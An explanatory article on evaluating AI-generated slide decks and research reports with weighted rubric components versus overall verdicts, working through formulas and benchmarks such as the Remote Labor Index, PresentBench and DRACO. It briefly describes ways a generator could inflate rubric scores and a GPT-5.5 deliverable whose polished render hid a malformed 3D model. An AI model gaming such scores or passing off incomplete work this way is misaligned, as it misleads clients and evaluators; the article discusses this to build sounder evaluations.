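# Scoring generated documents with weighted rubric components, and what to do when the components disagree

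## Overall judgements, component scores and totals

Language models now produce slide decks, market reports and briefing papers in minutes, and the people who build, buy or train these systems need a way to tell how good the results are. These documents have no answer key, so someone has to judge them. The judge can give an overall judgement, which is a single verdict or mark given directly to the whole document, such as "6 out of 10" or "I would send this to the client". Or the judge can score several broad aspects of its quality separately (the components) and compute a single number from those scores (the total). A rubric is a written list of the components, with a weight for each.

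Many evaluators use the total in place of an overall judgement because it is easier to explain and automate. The two can differ widely on the same document, so evaluators have to test case by case how well the total matches the overall judgement.

### One deck, scored twice

Suppose a maker of bicycle parts asks an AI system for a ten-slide deck to help its board decide whether to open a second warehouse. The operations director reads the deck once, start to finish, as the board would, and gives it 4 out of 10. The recommendation is based on faster deliveries, but the largest chart, coloured to catch the eye, plots rent, so the board will spend the meeting talking about rent.

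A second evaluator scores three components from 0 to 10. Rendering gets 9: the file opens, the images load and the text stays inside its boxes. Content gets 7, because the figures are right but one option has no cost estimate. Visual design gets 6, tidy and a little dull. The company's rubric has weights of 2 for rendering, 5 for content and 3 for visual design, and the usual formula is a weighted average:

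total = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here each s is a component score and each w is its weight. For this deck the total is (2×9 + 5×7 + 3×6) / (2 + 5 + 3) = 71/10 = 7.1.

One evaluator scored the deck 4 and the other scored it 7.1, and neither was careless. The rent chart loses no points for content because it is accurate, and none for visual design because it is clean. The fault is in how the chart relates to the argument, which none of the three components covers.

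Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the total on the same 0-to-10 scale as the scores. Only the ratios between weights matter, so weights of 20, 50 and 30 would also give 7.1. If a component doesn't apply to a document, the evaluator can drop it from both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The component scores need a common scale, because a component scored out of 100 would outweigh two scored out of 10.

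The aggregation is the rule that turns scores into a total, most commonly a weighted average. A weighted average allows compensation, meaning a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. A second deck with 5 for rendering, 8 for content and 7 for visual design also totals 7.1, although text runs off the edge of two slides. An evaluator who finds that unacceptable can add a gate, a requirement that a document must meet before its other scores count.

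The multipliers 2, 5 and 3 are stated weights. A component's effective weight is how much it moves the total or the ranking, which depends on how its scores vary. If the company scores fifty decks, and rendering always scores 9 or 10 while content ranges from 3 to 9, rendering can shift the total by at most 0.2 points and content by 3. Rendering's stated weight is 20%, but its effective weight in ranking these decks is close to zero. This is called saturation, where nearly all the documents have reached the top of the scale, so the component no longer separates them.

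Components can be broken down into criteria, which are single statements that an evaluator can often check with a yes or no, such as "every chart has labelled axes" or "each option has a cost estimate". If the deck meets 7 of 10 content criteria, its content score might be 7. Aggregation then happens twice, from criteria to components and from components to the total.

The evaluator can be a person or an LLM judge, a language model (often one that also reads images) that does the scoring.

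### Where the two methods come from

Teachers and examination boards were choosing between holistic and analytic marking long before language models. A reader marking holistically gives an essay one mark, while a reader marking analytically gives separate marks for features such as content, organisation and grammar, and usually adds them up.

Overall marks given without guidance have often been unreliable. In a 1961 study, *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton had 53 readers from several professions sort 300 student essays into nine grades, without telling them what to look for. Of the essays, 94% received at least seven different grades. The researchers traced much of the disagreement to differences in what readers valued most, whether ideas, organisation, wording, mechanics or personal style.

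One remedy was to keep the single mark and train the readers on shared sample essays. This is quick, and it suits an examining body that has to place thousands of candidates. The other was to write the components down. A well-known scheme for second-language writing, published by Holly Jacobs and colleagues in 1981, gives 30 points to content, 25 to language use, 20 each to organisation and vocabulary, and 5 to mechanics. The warehouse rubric has the same structure but covers a different subject. Analytic marks take longer but are more useful to learners, particularly second-language writers, whose skills are often uneven.

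In 2007, Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics and concluded that rubrics make scoring more consistent, especially when they are analytic, specific to the topic and backed by examples or training. They also concluded that a rubric does not by itself make the judgement valid. Markers can agree closely on scores that don't quite measure the quality of the essay.

### Why evaluators split the mark

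The most obvious reason is diagnosis. A mark of 4 tells the developers of the deck-writing system that something is wrong, while scores of 9, 7 and 6 tell them where to look. (In the warehouse case they'd look in the wrong place, but at least they could start.)

Components can also break a broad judgement into things that people can check. Two evaluators may disagree over whether a deck is "professional", but they can settle whether each option has a cost estimate by looking at the slide. An LLM judge can make the same check, and anyone who doubts its answer can verify it against the slide.

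A weighted total can also be less noisy than a single overall mark. Suppose each overall mark or component score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If the three component errors are independent, the error in the 2:5:3 total has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3²), or about 0.62 points. This improvement comes from averaging and has little to do with using components, since averaging overall marks from three people would reduce the figure to 0.58. The component errors are also unlikely to be independent when one judge scores one deck. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the figure rises to 0.83, and most of the gain can disappear if there is a halo effect, in which a general impression influences scores that should be separate.

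The last reason concerns training, where developers can use a score as a reward, the number that the training procedure tries to raise. Say a model produces an acceptable deck one time in forty, and the procedure compares sixteen attempts at each request. If the reward is only an accept-or-reject verdict, all sixteen attempts fail about two times in three (0.975¹⁶ ≈ 0.67), and the procedure has no better attempt to favour. Scoring the attempts on thirty yes-or-no criteria would nearly always show that some failures are better than others.

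### The case for a single verdict

All of these advantages depend on being able to judge a document's quality from its parts, which is doubtful for much professional work. In a good deck, the slides present an argument in order, the charts support it, and the level of detail suits the audience. An evaluator can try to add a criterion for each of these, but there will always be more to add, and the evaluator has to foresee every way in which good parts can fit together badly.

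The Remote Labor Index (RLI), a closely watched test of AI systems on paid work, uses overall judgements for this reason. The benchmark, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, graphic design and data analysis (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare its result with the professional's.

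In preliminary evaluations, the team had often found detailed rubrics for each project insufficient. A deliverable could satisfy the rubric's items and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in work such as design, where the requirements are hard to specify. This pilot finding is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison of the two methods, but the team had good reason to want an inexpensive checklist to work.

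Three evaluators independently rate each deliverable as a whole on a three-point scale, and the majority decides. A 1 means that a reasonable client would not accept it as the commissioned work. A 2 means that the client would accept it and that it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version. A 3 means that it is better than the professional's version. The headline figure, the automation rate, is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3.

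In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, helped in part by better supporting software and larger budgets, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newest results come from the 9 November 2026 release announced in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Anthropic's comparison gave 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence intervals for this measure, so it helps to convert the percentages to projects, which come to about 99, 51 and 50 out of 240. Fable 5.2 has a large lead, and the other two differ by about one project.

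A single verdict can fail to separate weak agents, as the case for components would predict. Every agent had an automation rate under 3%, so the rate barely distinguished them. Mazeika and colleagues got around this without components by showing evaluators two AI deliverables side by side and asking which was closer to acceptable. They used the answers to compute Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one in favour of the higher-rated agent. With human professionals fixed at 1,000, Manus scored 509 and the weakest agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 411.

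To diagnose the faults, they sorted roughly 400 evaluations by type of fault, using the written justifications that evaluators had to supply. Poor quality affected 45.6% of deliverables, missing or unfinished parts 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files 17.6%, and inconsistencies 14.8%, with some deliverables in more than one group. The inconsistencies are the most relevant to the argument about fit. In one example, a house changed its appearance from one 3D view to the next, although each image might have passed on its own.

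The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on the automation-rate verdict, but this is a weaker answer to the old complaint about overall marks than it seems, because nearly everything failed in 2025. Two raters who each passed one deliverable in forty at random would agree about 95% of the time. On the side-by-side comparisons, where the answer was less obvious, agreement was 56.9%, against 33% by chance, though evaluators seldom picked opposite winners. The researchers expected agreement on the main verdict to fall as AI work became more complex.

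Human verdicts are also slow and expensive, since each evaluation takes 11.4 minutes on average and each deliverable gets three. The Center for AI Safety therefore built an LLM judge that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team set the judge's threshold so that its acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then tested it on two newer models. Human evaluators accepted 6.25% of GPT-5.5's work, while the judge accepted 17.9%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 8.33% and 18.8%. The judge still ranked the models nearly correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect).

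One of GPT-5.5's deliverables shows how a judge can go wrong. The task was to produce a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's render looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model delivered with it was untextured and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to find this out. A criterion such as "the render shows the delivered model" would have prompted the judge to check, so the case supports specific criteria as well as overall verdicts.

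Overall judgements don't always agree with one another, either. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 scores almost twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the RLI, but Opus 5.5 stays ahead on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two other benchmarks in which a judge evaluates the deliverable. The result depends on the tasks, the judges and what the judges are asked.

Rubric percentages and acceptance rates measure different things. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used a rubric to score models on tasks that their colleagues do at the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. That score can't be compared with GPT-6 Astra's 20.8% on the RLI, which uses different tasks. But a model could meet 65% of the criteria on every task and still finish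 none of them to a standard that an employer would accept. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models the following month, and none met what Epoch calls its employee standard.

Anyone who wants to use the 7.1 in place of the director's 4 therefore needs to find out whether the components cover what makes a deck good, including how its parts fit together, and whether the judge scores them separately or bases all three scores on one impression. They also need to find out whether the people who have to use the decks would rank them in the same order as the total scores do.

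## Choosing and measuring components for slide decks

An evaluator has to turn each component, such as "content", into a procedure that gives a deck a numerical score. This procedure matters more than the component's name, because two rubrics can each give content a fifth of the weight but measure it differently. One might count the slides that mention the topic, while the other compares every figure with its source.

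Two designs from 2025 were early attempts at this. *AutoPresent* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SlidesBench, in which a model makes a single slide from written instructions and a program compares it with the original slide that the instructions describe. The program scores how much of the two slides' elements match, and how similar the matched elements are in content, colour and position. The position score is 1 minus the larger of the horizontal and vertical shifts, each measured as a fraction of the slide's width or height. A logo that moves 70% of the way across the slide therefore scores 0.3 for position, even if it looks just as good there. Because a good slide may look nothing like the original, Ge and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark the text, images, layout and colour from 0 to 5 without seeing the original. A slide whose code didn't run got zero in the overall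 scores.

*PPTAgent* (Zheng, Guan and colleagues, 2025) scored whole decks with PPTEval. GPT-4o marks the content and design of each slide from 1 to 5, then marks coherence once for the deck, and the total is the unweighted average of the three. The summary criterion for content covers concise, grammatical text with relevant images. It does not cover whether the text is true, and it is the same for every deck.

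### Formulas that count slides and words

In *Learning to Present*, Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) used a rubric score to train a small language model to make business decks, so they needed a score that a program could compute thousands of times. The model gets a brief with a topic, an audience and a target number of slides, does some research, and writes the slides in HTML. The total score is a weighted average of six components, each scored from 0 to 1.

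| Component | Weight | Basis of the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structure | 1 | Titles, sections and word counts |
| Rendering | 2 | Slides made, slides that turn into images, required HTML |
| Design from code | 1.5 | An LLM judge reads the HTML of each slide |
| Design from screenshot | 1.5 | An LLM judge looks at a picture of each slide |
| Content | 2 | Topic words, overlap with the research, repetition, outline coverage |
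| Reconstruction | 2 | A language model guesses the brief from the deck |

The weights add up to 10, so a component with a weight of 2 makes up 20% of the total.

A slide's structure score is the sum of four parts, each worth up to 0.25. Suppose a slide in the warehouse deck has a title, which earns the full 0.25. It has four sections where the target was three, which earns partial credit of 0.10. It has 60 words where the target was 80, which earns 0.25 × 60/80, or about 0.19. No section is empty, which earns another 0.25. The total is 0.79, and it would be the same if the slide's words were in random order.

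The rendering formula is:

rendering = 0.4 × min(slides made / slides requested, 1) + 0.3 × (slides rendered / slides made) + 0.3 × (1 if the required HTML is present, otherwise 0)

If the brief asks for ten slides and the model makes eight that all render properly, the score is 0.32 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.92. The missing 0.08 comes from the two missing slides. A slide with text running off its edge still converts to an image, so it loses no points, and a rendering score of 1.0 doesn't mean that nothing is cut off.

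The content score is 35% topic relevance, 25% factual grounding, 20% uniqueness and 20% narrative flow, but the measurements are weaker than these names suggest. Topic relevance depends on slides mentioning words from the topic, so a slide about "the new depot" could lose marks in a deck about a second warehouse. Factual grounding is overlap with the research results. If that means shared words, "rent would rise by 12%" and "rent would fall by 12%" would score almost the same. Uniqueness is the share of slides that don't repeat another slide, and narrative flow is how much of the model's own outline the deck covers.

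Reconstruction is the most original component, and Kumar and Arunachalam call it the inverse specification reward. A language model sees only the finished deck and guesses the topic, audience, number of slides and key themes. The system then compares the guesses with the brief:

reconstruction = 0.40 × topic + 0.25 × audience + 0.15 × slide count + 0.20 × themes

This tests the deck as a whole, so it can catch problems that a check of each slide might miss, such as a reader being unable to tell what the deck is about or whom it is for. Its weakness is that the comparison relies heavily on shared words. If the topic in the brief is "second warehouse decision" and the guess is "opening a second warehouse", two of the three topic words match, which might earn 0.67. The guess "company directors" shares no words with "board", so the audience score is 0. The slide count is right and scores 1. The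 system also compares the guessed themes with the topic words, so "delivery times", "rent" and "staffing" score 0. The result is 0.40 × 0.67 + 0.15 = 0.42, although the model interpreted the deck correctly.

The opposite error is also easy to make. If the title slide reads "Second warehouse decision: a briefing for the board", the model can copy most of its answers from that slide, even if the other nine are muddled.

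Kumar and Arunachalam describe their six dimensions as orthogonal, meaning that each measures something separate, but the formulas share inputs. Slide count determines 40% of rendering and 15% of reconstruction. Each of those components makes up 20% of the total, so slide count accounts for 11% of it, more than the structure component does. Matching the words of the topic accounts for another 19%, through one part of content and two parts of reconstruction. Together, slide count and word matching determine about 30% of the total.

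### Yes-or-no criteria checked against a source

A deck that summarises a report can be checked much more directly, by comparing it with the report. *PresentBench* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 238 tasks built around this comparison. Each task comes with source material (34 pages on average), such as a research paper, textbook chapter or earnings release, and detailed instructions about what the deck must contain. The researchers wrote yes-or-no criteria for each task by hand and grouped them into five components. The examples below are from a task based on a textbook chapter about data storage.

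| Component | Criteria per task | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presentation fundamentals | 13.0 | The slides follow a logical order |
| Visual design and layout | 17.0 | No slide has more than six bullet points |
| Content completeness | 12.6 | The deck contrasts two standards for encoding text |
| Content correctness | 11.5 | The deck gives the right rule for a logic gate |
| Content fidelity | One per slide | Everything on slide 8 comes from the source |

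The first four rows add up to the average of 54.1 criteria that Chen and colleagues report. That total excludes fidelity because the number of slides varies.

The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, assesses each criterion in a separate call and gives reasons, with slide numbers where possible. A deck that partly meets a criterion gets a "no". The researchers wanted to avoid having the judge weigh accuracy, coverage and appearance at once, which they see as a weakness of broad criteria like those in PPTEval. Their approach requires more than 70 calls for a 20-slide deck.

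A component's score is the share of its criteria that the deck meets, and the total is the average of the five component scores. Each component is therefore worth 20 points on a 100-point scale, but criteria in different components can carry different weights. One fundamentals criterion is worth about 1.5 points, one visual criterion about 1.2 and one correctness criterion about 1.7. In a 20-slide deck, each fidelity criterion is worth 1 point.

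Chen and colleagues compare correctness to recall and fidelity to precision, two measures from information retrieval. If someone searches an archive for every letter about a lawsuit, recall is the share of the relevant letters that the search found, and precision is the share of the letters found that are relevant. To score correctness, the judge checks that each item on the list of required content is in the deck and right. To score fidelity, the judge checks that the source supports everything on each slide.

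A deck needs both a fidelity score and a correctness score. If a task requires twelve facts, a three-slide deck that states three of them accurately could score 100% on fidelity but 25% on correctness. A ten-slide deck that states all twelve accurately but adds an invented figure to every slide would score 100% on correctness and 0% on fidelity.

The fidelity score is only loosely comparable to precision, because the judge counts slides rather than claims. Suppose a deck makes 40 claims, of which four are false and on different slides. The deck scores 60% if it has ten slides and 80% if it has 20. The instructions limit the slide count, which restricts how much a deck can raise its score by spreading the same claims over more slides.

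A missing item counts against the deck under both completeness and correctness. If the deck leaves out the rule for the logic gate, it can lose about 1.6 points for completeness and 1.7 for correctness, or 3.3 in all. If it includes the rule but gets it wrong, it loses only the 1.7, plus a point if the slide also fails the fidelity check. The overlap is deliberate, because otherwise a deck could protect its score by leaving out everything difficult. But a reader can't tell from a low correctness score alone whether the deck is wrong or merely incomplete.

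The published checklist also shows how hard it is to write criteria that each test one thing. One completeness criterion covers three kinds of storage device and four measures of disk performance. Partial success counts as "no", so a deck that leaves out one of the seven items gets the same "no" as a deck that leaves out all of them.

One correctness criterion covers how to negate a binary number. It requires the textbook's method, which is to copy the digits from the right through the first 1 and flip the rest. It rejects "invert and add 1", although that method is also correct and gives the same answer. The criterion therefore measures agreement with the textbook, which suits a deck for a course that uses that book. A user who just wanted a correct explanation would need a different criterion.

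Some of the visual and fundamentals criteria overlap too. One slide crammed with small text could make the deck fail the criteria for conciseness, balance of text and visuals, bullet points, visual appeal and font size, which would lower its score by about 6 points. Three other criteria concern the consistency, proportions and labelling of charts, and a deck without charts, diagrams or tables must get a "no" on all three. This makes sense where the instructions call for charts, but for a deck that doesn't need them, the evaluator would do better to leave these criteria out.

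### Measurements of the rendered slide

A program can measure many visual faults from their geometry, without a judge. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and Alibaba, gives formulas for five of them. The team used the scores as a reward for whole decks. The earlier AeSlides project had tried rule-based layout rewards on one slide at a time.

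A browser first lays out each slide, because HTML alone doesn't show where everything will end up. The whitespace score comes from the pixels of a screenshot, the aspect ratio score from the height of the finished page, and the scores for collisions, balance and font size from the positions and sizes of the boxes the browser draws.

To measure whitespace, the program turns the screenshot grey, blurs it slightly and calculates how much the brightness varies around each pixel. A pixel counts as content if the standard deviation around it is at least 7.5 on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The program trims the margins and finds r, the share of the remaining pixels that count as content. The score is 0 if r is 0.2 or less, and 1 if r is 0.7 or more. In between:

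z = (r − 0.2) / 0.5

score = 3z² − 2z³

If a chart and a short paragraph fill half of the trimmed slide, r is 0.5, z is 0.6 and the score is 1.08 − 0.43 = 0.65. Adding a text panel that raises r to 0.6 lifts the score to 0.90, even if the panel isn't worth reading.

The measure also has some limitations. A detailed photograph of warehouse shelves counts as content, while the middle of a large, plain coloured panel may count as empty. Once r passes 0.7, further crowding does not change the score. A title slide with a few words could score close to 0, and the published formula makes no exception for title slides.

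The other four scores work as follows:

- The aspect ratio score is exp(−16e² − 64d²), where e is the natural logarithm of the slide's width-to-height ratio divided by 16/9. If the slide is too tall, d is the amount by which −e exceeds 0.04, and otherwise it is 0. Tall slides get the extra penalty because they usually mean that the content has overflowed.
- The collision score starts at 1 and loses 0.5 for each overlap between elements and for each element within 8 pixels of the edge. An overlap counts if it covers at least 10 square pixels and 10% of the smaller element.
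- The balance score compares the area of the content on the left and right, and at the top and bottom, with some allowance for lopsided designs.
- The font score is based on the share of the text area with type of a readable size, from 14 to 52 pixels, with half credit for 12 to 14. It loses another 0.5 if any text other than a footnote is smaller than 12 pixels.

One slide from the warehouse deck might then come out like this:

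| Measure | What is on the slide | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aspect ratio | A long cost table stretches the page from 720 to 800 pixels | 0.64 |
| Whitespace | Content fills half of the trimmed slide | 0.65 |
| Collisions | One label touches the edge | 0.50 |
| Balance | 70% of the content area is on the left, with top and bottom equal | 0.89 |
| Font size | An 11-pixel legend takes up 5% of the text area, and the rest is 16 pixels | 0.36 |

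The slide's total is the unweighted mean, 0.61, and the deck's total is the mean over its slides. The small legend lowers the slide's score more than the table that stretches the page does, because of the fixed deduction. Without that deduction, the font score would be 0.86. Whoever set it at 0.5 made a judgment of taste that a board would mind the legend more than the table.

These scores take little compute and are repeatable, and anyone can trace a low score to the element that caused it. But they mostly detect faults, and a slide without faults can still be dull or irrelevant. The team leaves content out of the reward and relies on an earlier training stage for it. They suggest that future work could train a content judge on decks that people have scored.

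### Choosing how to measure

A rule is a better choice than a judge for clearly defined properties, such as slide count or type size. A rule can only measure a proxy for something like whether a chart supports its title, so the evaluator needs a judge and has to check the judge as well. Ge and colleagues compared GPT-4o's marks with those of two people on the original, human-made slides and found agreement of 74% to 85% on their four scores, measured by intraclass correlation. These figures may not hold for AI-generated slides, which have faults that human designers rarely produce.

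The judge or rule also needs an input, such as the deck's source code or screenshots of its slides. The source code gives exact font sizes and shows whether a chart is a real chart or a picture of one, but a judge reading code can easily miss an overlap that is obvious on the screen. In *Learning to Present*, decks by Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.76 for design when the judge read the code and 0.57 when it saw screenshots. Part of that gap may come from differences between the two prompts, but an evaluator who used only the code would have seen only the higher score.

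Screenshots and PDFs also hide animations and whether a deck can be edited. Chen and colleagues, for example, convert PowerPoint files to PDF before judging. *SlidesGen-Bench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores editability as a separate component, with levels that run from static images, through editable charts, to decks with working animation. A system that fails one level gets no credit for the levels above it. Editability would matter a good deal to the operations director who has to correct a rent figure the night before the board meeting, but none of the three systems above would help predict it.

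An evaluator can score each slide separately or the deck as a whole. Averaging slide scores can hide a serious fault, since nine perfect slides and one illegible one average 0.9, even if the illegible one is the recommendation. It also misses anything that depends on the order of the slides. When Zheng and colleagues removed the outlining step from their own slide generator, coherence, which the judge scores on the whole deck, fell from 4.48 to 3.36 out of 5. Content went from 3.28 to 3.24 and design from 3.27 to 3.30, so an evaluator using only those two components would have found almost no benefit from outlining.

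Appearance can also be measured across a whole deck. Yang and colleagues calculate how much visual complexity changes from one slide to the next, and use this to penalise decks that are crowded throughout.

Generic criteria can be reused for any deck, but they don't test whether a particular deck has the facts its audience needs. Testing that requires criteria written for the specific task. Writing 54 by hand for each task is feasible for a benchmark but unrealistic for a company that makes a different deck every day, so several teams have had language models write them. The Peking University and Alibaba team generated 4,802 practice tasks with about 44 criteria each. They kept the facts that the criteria test out of the task instructions, so that a model couldn't earn points by copying them.

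Yang and colleagues score content with a quiz. Language models write ten multiple-choice questions about the source document, five on concepts and five on data. Another model tries to answer them from the slides alone, and the content score is the share it gets right. This is a stricter test than guessing the topic and audience. In Chen and colleagues' terms, though, it measures recall and very little precision, because an invented claim lowers the score only if it interferes with one of the ten answers.

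### Finding overlaps and gaps

Evaluators can find some overlaps between components by reading their definitions. *DeepSlide* (2026) lowers the legibility score if a slide has text below size 12 or more than 140 words. A model that processes images gives a separate aesthetic score and favours readable decks. Tiny text is therefore likely to lower both scores.

One way to keep components separate is to limit what the judge sees. *InfoVis* (2026) scores adherence to the design instructions and aesthetic quality separately, and the judge scores aesthetics from the image alone. An unattractive slide can then still get a low aesthetic score even if it uses every colour and font the client specified.

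Correlated component scores suggest that the components overlap but don't prove it. Good systems tend to be good at several things, so content and design scores can rise together even when the measurements are separate. A more direct test is to take a good deck, introduce one fault and score it again. Shrinking all the text to 11 pixels should lower the design score without changing the content score. Deleting two slides from a ten-slide deck in *Learning to Present* would lower the rendering and reconstruction scores, and possibly the content score too, if the deck no longer covers its outline.

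The same test shows that a component is missing when a fault that people mind doesn't change any score. A component may also be missing if people consistently prefer one of two decks with nearly equal component scores, or if their written complaints don't fit under any component.

If the warehouse deck's largest chart, which plots rent, were replaced with an equally large and tidy chart of delivery times, the director would probably raise the mark of 4 considerably. The five layout scores would hardly change, and neither would the scores from the formulas in *Learning to Present*, as long as the slide still mentioned the warehouse. One of PresentBench's fundamentals criteria is that each slide contains only the most relevant information, so its judge might well penalize the rent chart. If it did, the deck would lose about 1.5 points out of 100.

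## Choosing and measuring components for written reports

Suppose the board of the bicycle-parts company is still undecided and asks for a written report on the second warehouse. Deep research agents, the AI systems that do this kind of work, search the web, read what they find and write a report with citations, often thousands of words long. Layout matters less in a report than in a deck. The evaluator has to judge whether the facts are right, whether the citations support the claims, and whether the report covers what the reader needs, analyses the facts instead of only listing them, and is readable.

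### Expert criteria with points and penalties

*DRACO* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 research tasks that the AI search company Perplexity built from real requests to its own research product. Twenty-six experts, including medical professionals, lawyers and financial analysts, worked on the rubrics. For each task, one expert usually spent 45 to 60 minutes drafting a rubric with help from a language model, and another expert proposed changes. To guard against saturation, the team then used the rubric to score a report from Perplexity's own system, and sent the rubric back to the first expert if the report scored above 90%. This happened with about 45% of the tasks.

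An LLM judge gives a yes or no on each criterion, and each criterion has its own weight. Most criteria describe something the report should contain. The rest are negative criteria, which describe a fault, so a "yes" subtracts points. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, includes the negative criterion "The response discusses IRC Section 355" for a question to which that section of US tax law is irrelevant. In *DRACO*, penalties outside medicine typically range from 10 to 25 points. In medicine they range from 50 points for harmful clinical guidance to 500 for dangerous recommendations, while no single criterion can earn more than 20.

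*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the criteria in each section. The last column gives Perplexity's own averages.

| Section | Criteria | Share of all criteria | Negative criteria per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual accuracy | 2,048 | 52% | 0.4 |
| Breadth and depth of analysis | 855 | 22% | 1.1 |
| Presentation | 556 | 14% | 1.8 |
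| Citations | 475 | 12% | 0.9 |
| Total | 3,934 | 100% | 4.2 |

The name "factual accuracy" is slightly misleading because this rubric section mostly measures recall, as PresentBench's correctness score does. Nearly all of its criteria are facts that the report must state correctly, so omitting a fact lowers the score as much as getting it wrong. A false statement about anything the experts didn't list usually doesn't affect the score, and the section has no equivalent of PresentBench's fidelity check.

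### Working one report through the rubric

A small rubric of this kind for the warehouse report might give these results:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the rent for the new site | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Gives the length of the lease | +8 | Yes | 8 |
| Gives current delivery times | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Estimates staffing costs | +7 | No | 0 |
| Weighs the extra cost against the gain from faster deliveries | +10 | No | 0 |
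| Cites the landlord's offer as the source for the rent | +6 | Yes | 6 |
| Opens with a recommendation | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Says the site has planning permission, which it lacks | −15 | Yes | −15 |
| Recommends a site that is over budget | −10 | No | 0 |

The report earns 33 points and loses 15, which leaves 18. To turn this into a percentage, the evaluator has to choose a denominator. Perplexity's team divides by the sum of the positive weights, 50, so the report scores 36%. Without the false statement about planning permission, it would have scored 66%.

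*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how research agents revise their reports, gives the reason for leaving out the negative weights. The best possible result on a negative criterion is to avoid the fault, which adds no points, so the positive weights alone make up the maximum. Other calculations give very different results:

| Calculation | This report | Perfect report | Blank report |
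| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points ÷ positive weights (50) | 36% | 100% | 0% |
| Points ÷ all weights, keeping the minus signs (25) | 72% | 200% | 0% |
| Points ÷ all weights, ignoring the minus signs (75) | 24% | 67% | 0% |
| Share of the nine criteria passed, ignoring weights | 67% | 100% | 22% |

If the denominator keeps the minus signs on penalties, adding a penalty can raise a report's score. For example, if the evaluator added another 10-point penalty and the report avoided that fault, the denominator would fall to 15 and the score would rise to 120%. If the denominator ignores the minus signs, no report can reach 100%.

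The last row is a pass rate, which *DRACO* includes alongside the main score because it doesn't depend on the weights. It counts an avoided fault as a success, so a blank page would pass about 11% of the benchmark's criteria.

Perplexity's team also raises any score below 0% to 0%. Suppose a medical rubric offers 150 points, and a report earns 120 of them but loses 500 for a dangerous recommendation. It would score −253% without this floor and 0% with it, the same as a blank report. The recommendation would lower the system's average over 100 tasks by 3.3 percentage points without the floor and only 0.8 with it. With the floor, a penalty of 120 would have had the same effect as the penalty of 500. Wu and colleagues kept negative scores when they used the same rubrics in an experiment. They also had the judge score each criterion from 0 to 4, so a report that partly committed a fault could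 lose only part of the points.

### The number of criteria as a hidden weight

The rubrics add all the criteria into one weighted sum, with no separate weight for each section, so a section's share of the score depends on both the number and the weights of its criteria. If the weights are similar, a section with four times as many criteria as another counts for about four times as much.

Factual accuracy accounts for 58% of the criteria in finance tasks and 45% in law tasks. Some of this difference makes sense, because a financial report contains more figures to check. But facts are also easier than analysis to split into separate criteria. An evaluator could split "gives the rent", worth 10 points, into the amount, the currency and the date, worth 10 points each, and the rent would then count three times as much. A criterion such as "weighs the extra cost against the gain" is harder to split.

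Giving important criteria higher weights may not be enough to correct this. *Autorubric* (2026) describes another benchmark, ResearcherBench, whose rubrics give core findings a weight of 3, supporting points 2 and minor details 1. Only 14% of the criteria are core findings, 51% are supporting points and 35% are minor details. Core findings therefore have 23% of the total weight (3 × 14 / (3 × 14 + 2 × 51 + 1 × 35)), and supporting points have 57%. Across the benchmark, reports could miss every core finding and still collect about 77% of the available weight.

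Hidden weights can also change a ranking. In the *DRACO* results from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 with web search scored 59.8% and Google's Gemini Deep Research scored 59.0%. With equal weights on the four sections, Gemini would have led by about 63% to 61%, because it scored 87.1% on presentation and Opus scored 73.8%.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by scoring each component, then combining the scores with fixed weights. *ICBCBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial reports, gives 80% of the total to an expert rubric, 10% to whether the citations are consistent with the claims, and 10% to the quality of the sources. Adding criteria to the rubric changes the balance within the 80% but not the citations' share of the total. These are the stated weights, and the effective weights may differ.

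### Rubrics with simpler weights

The criteria in DRACO began as drafts written with a language model. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people write everything in *ResearchRubrics* because they worried that reviewers who start from a model's draft will stay too close to it. The benchmark has 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria. The writers had strong technical or scientific backgrounds and chose subjects they knew, but weren't necessarily specialists in them.

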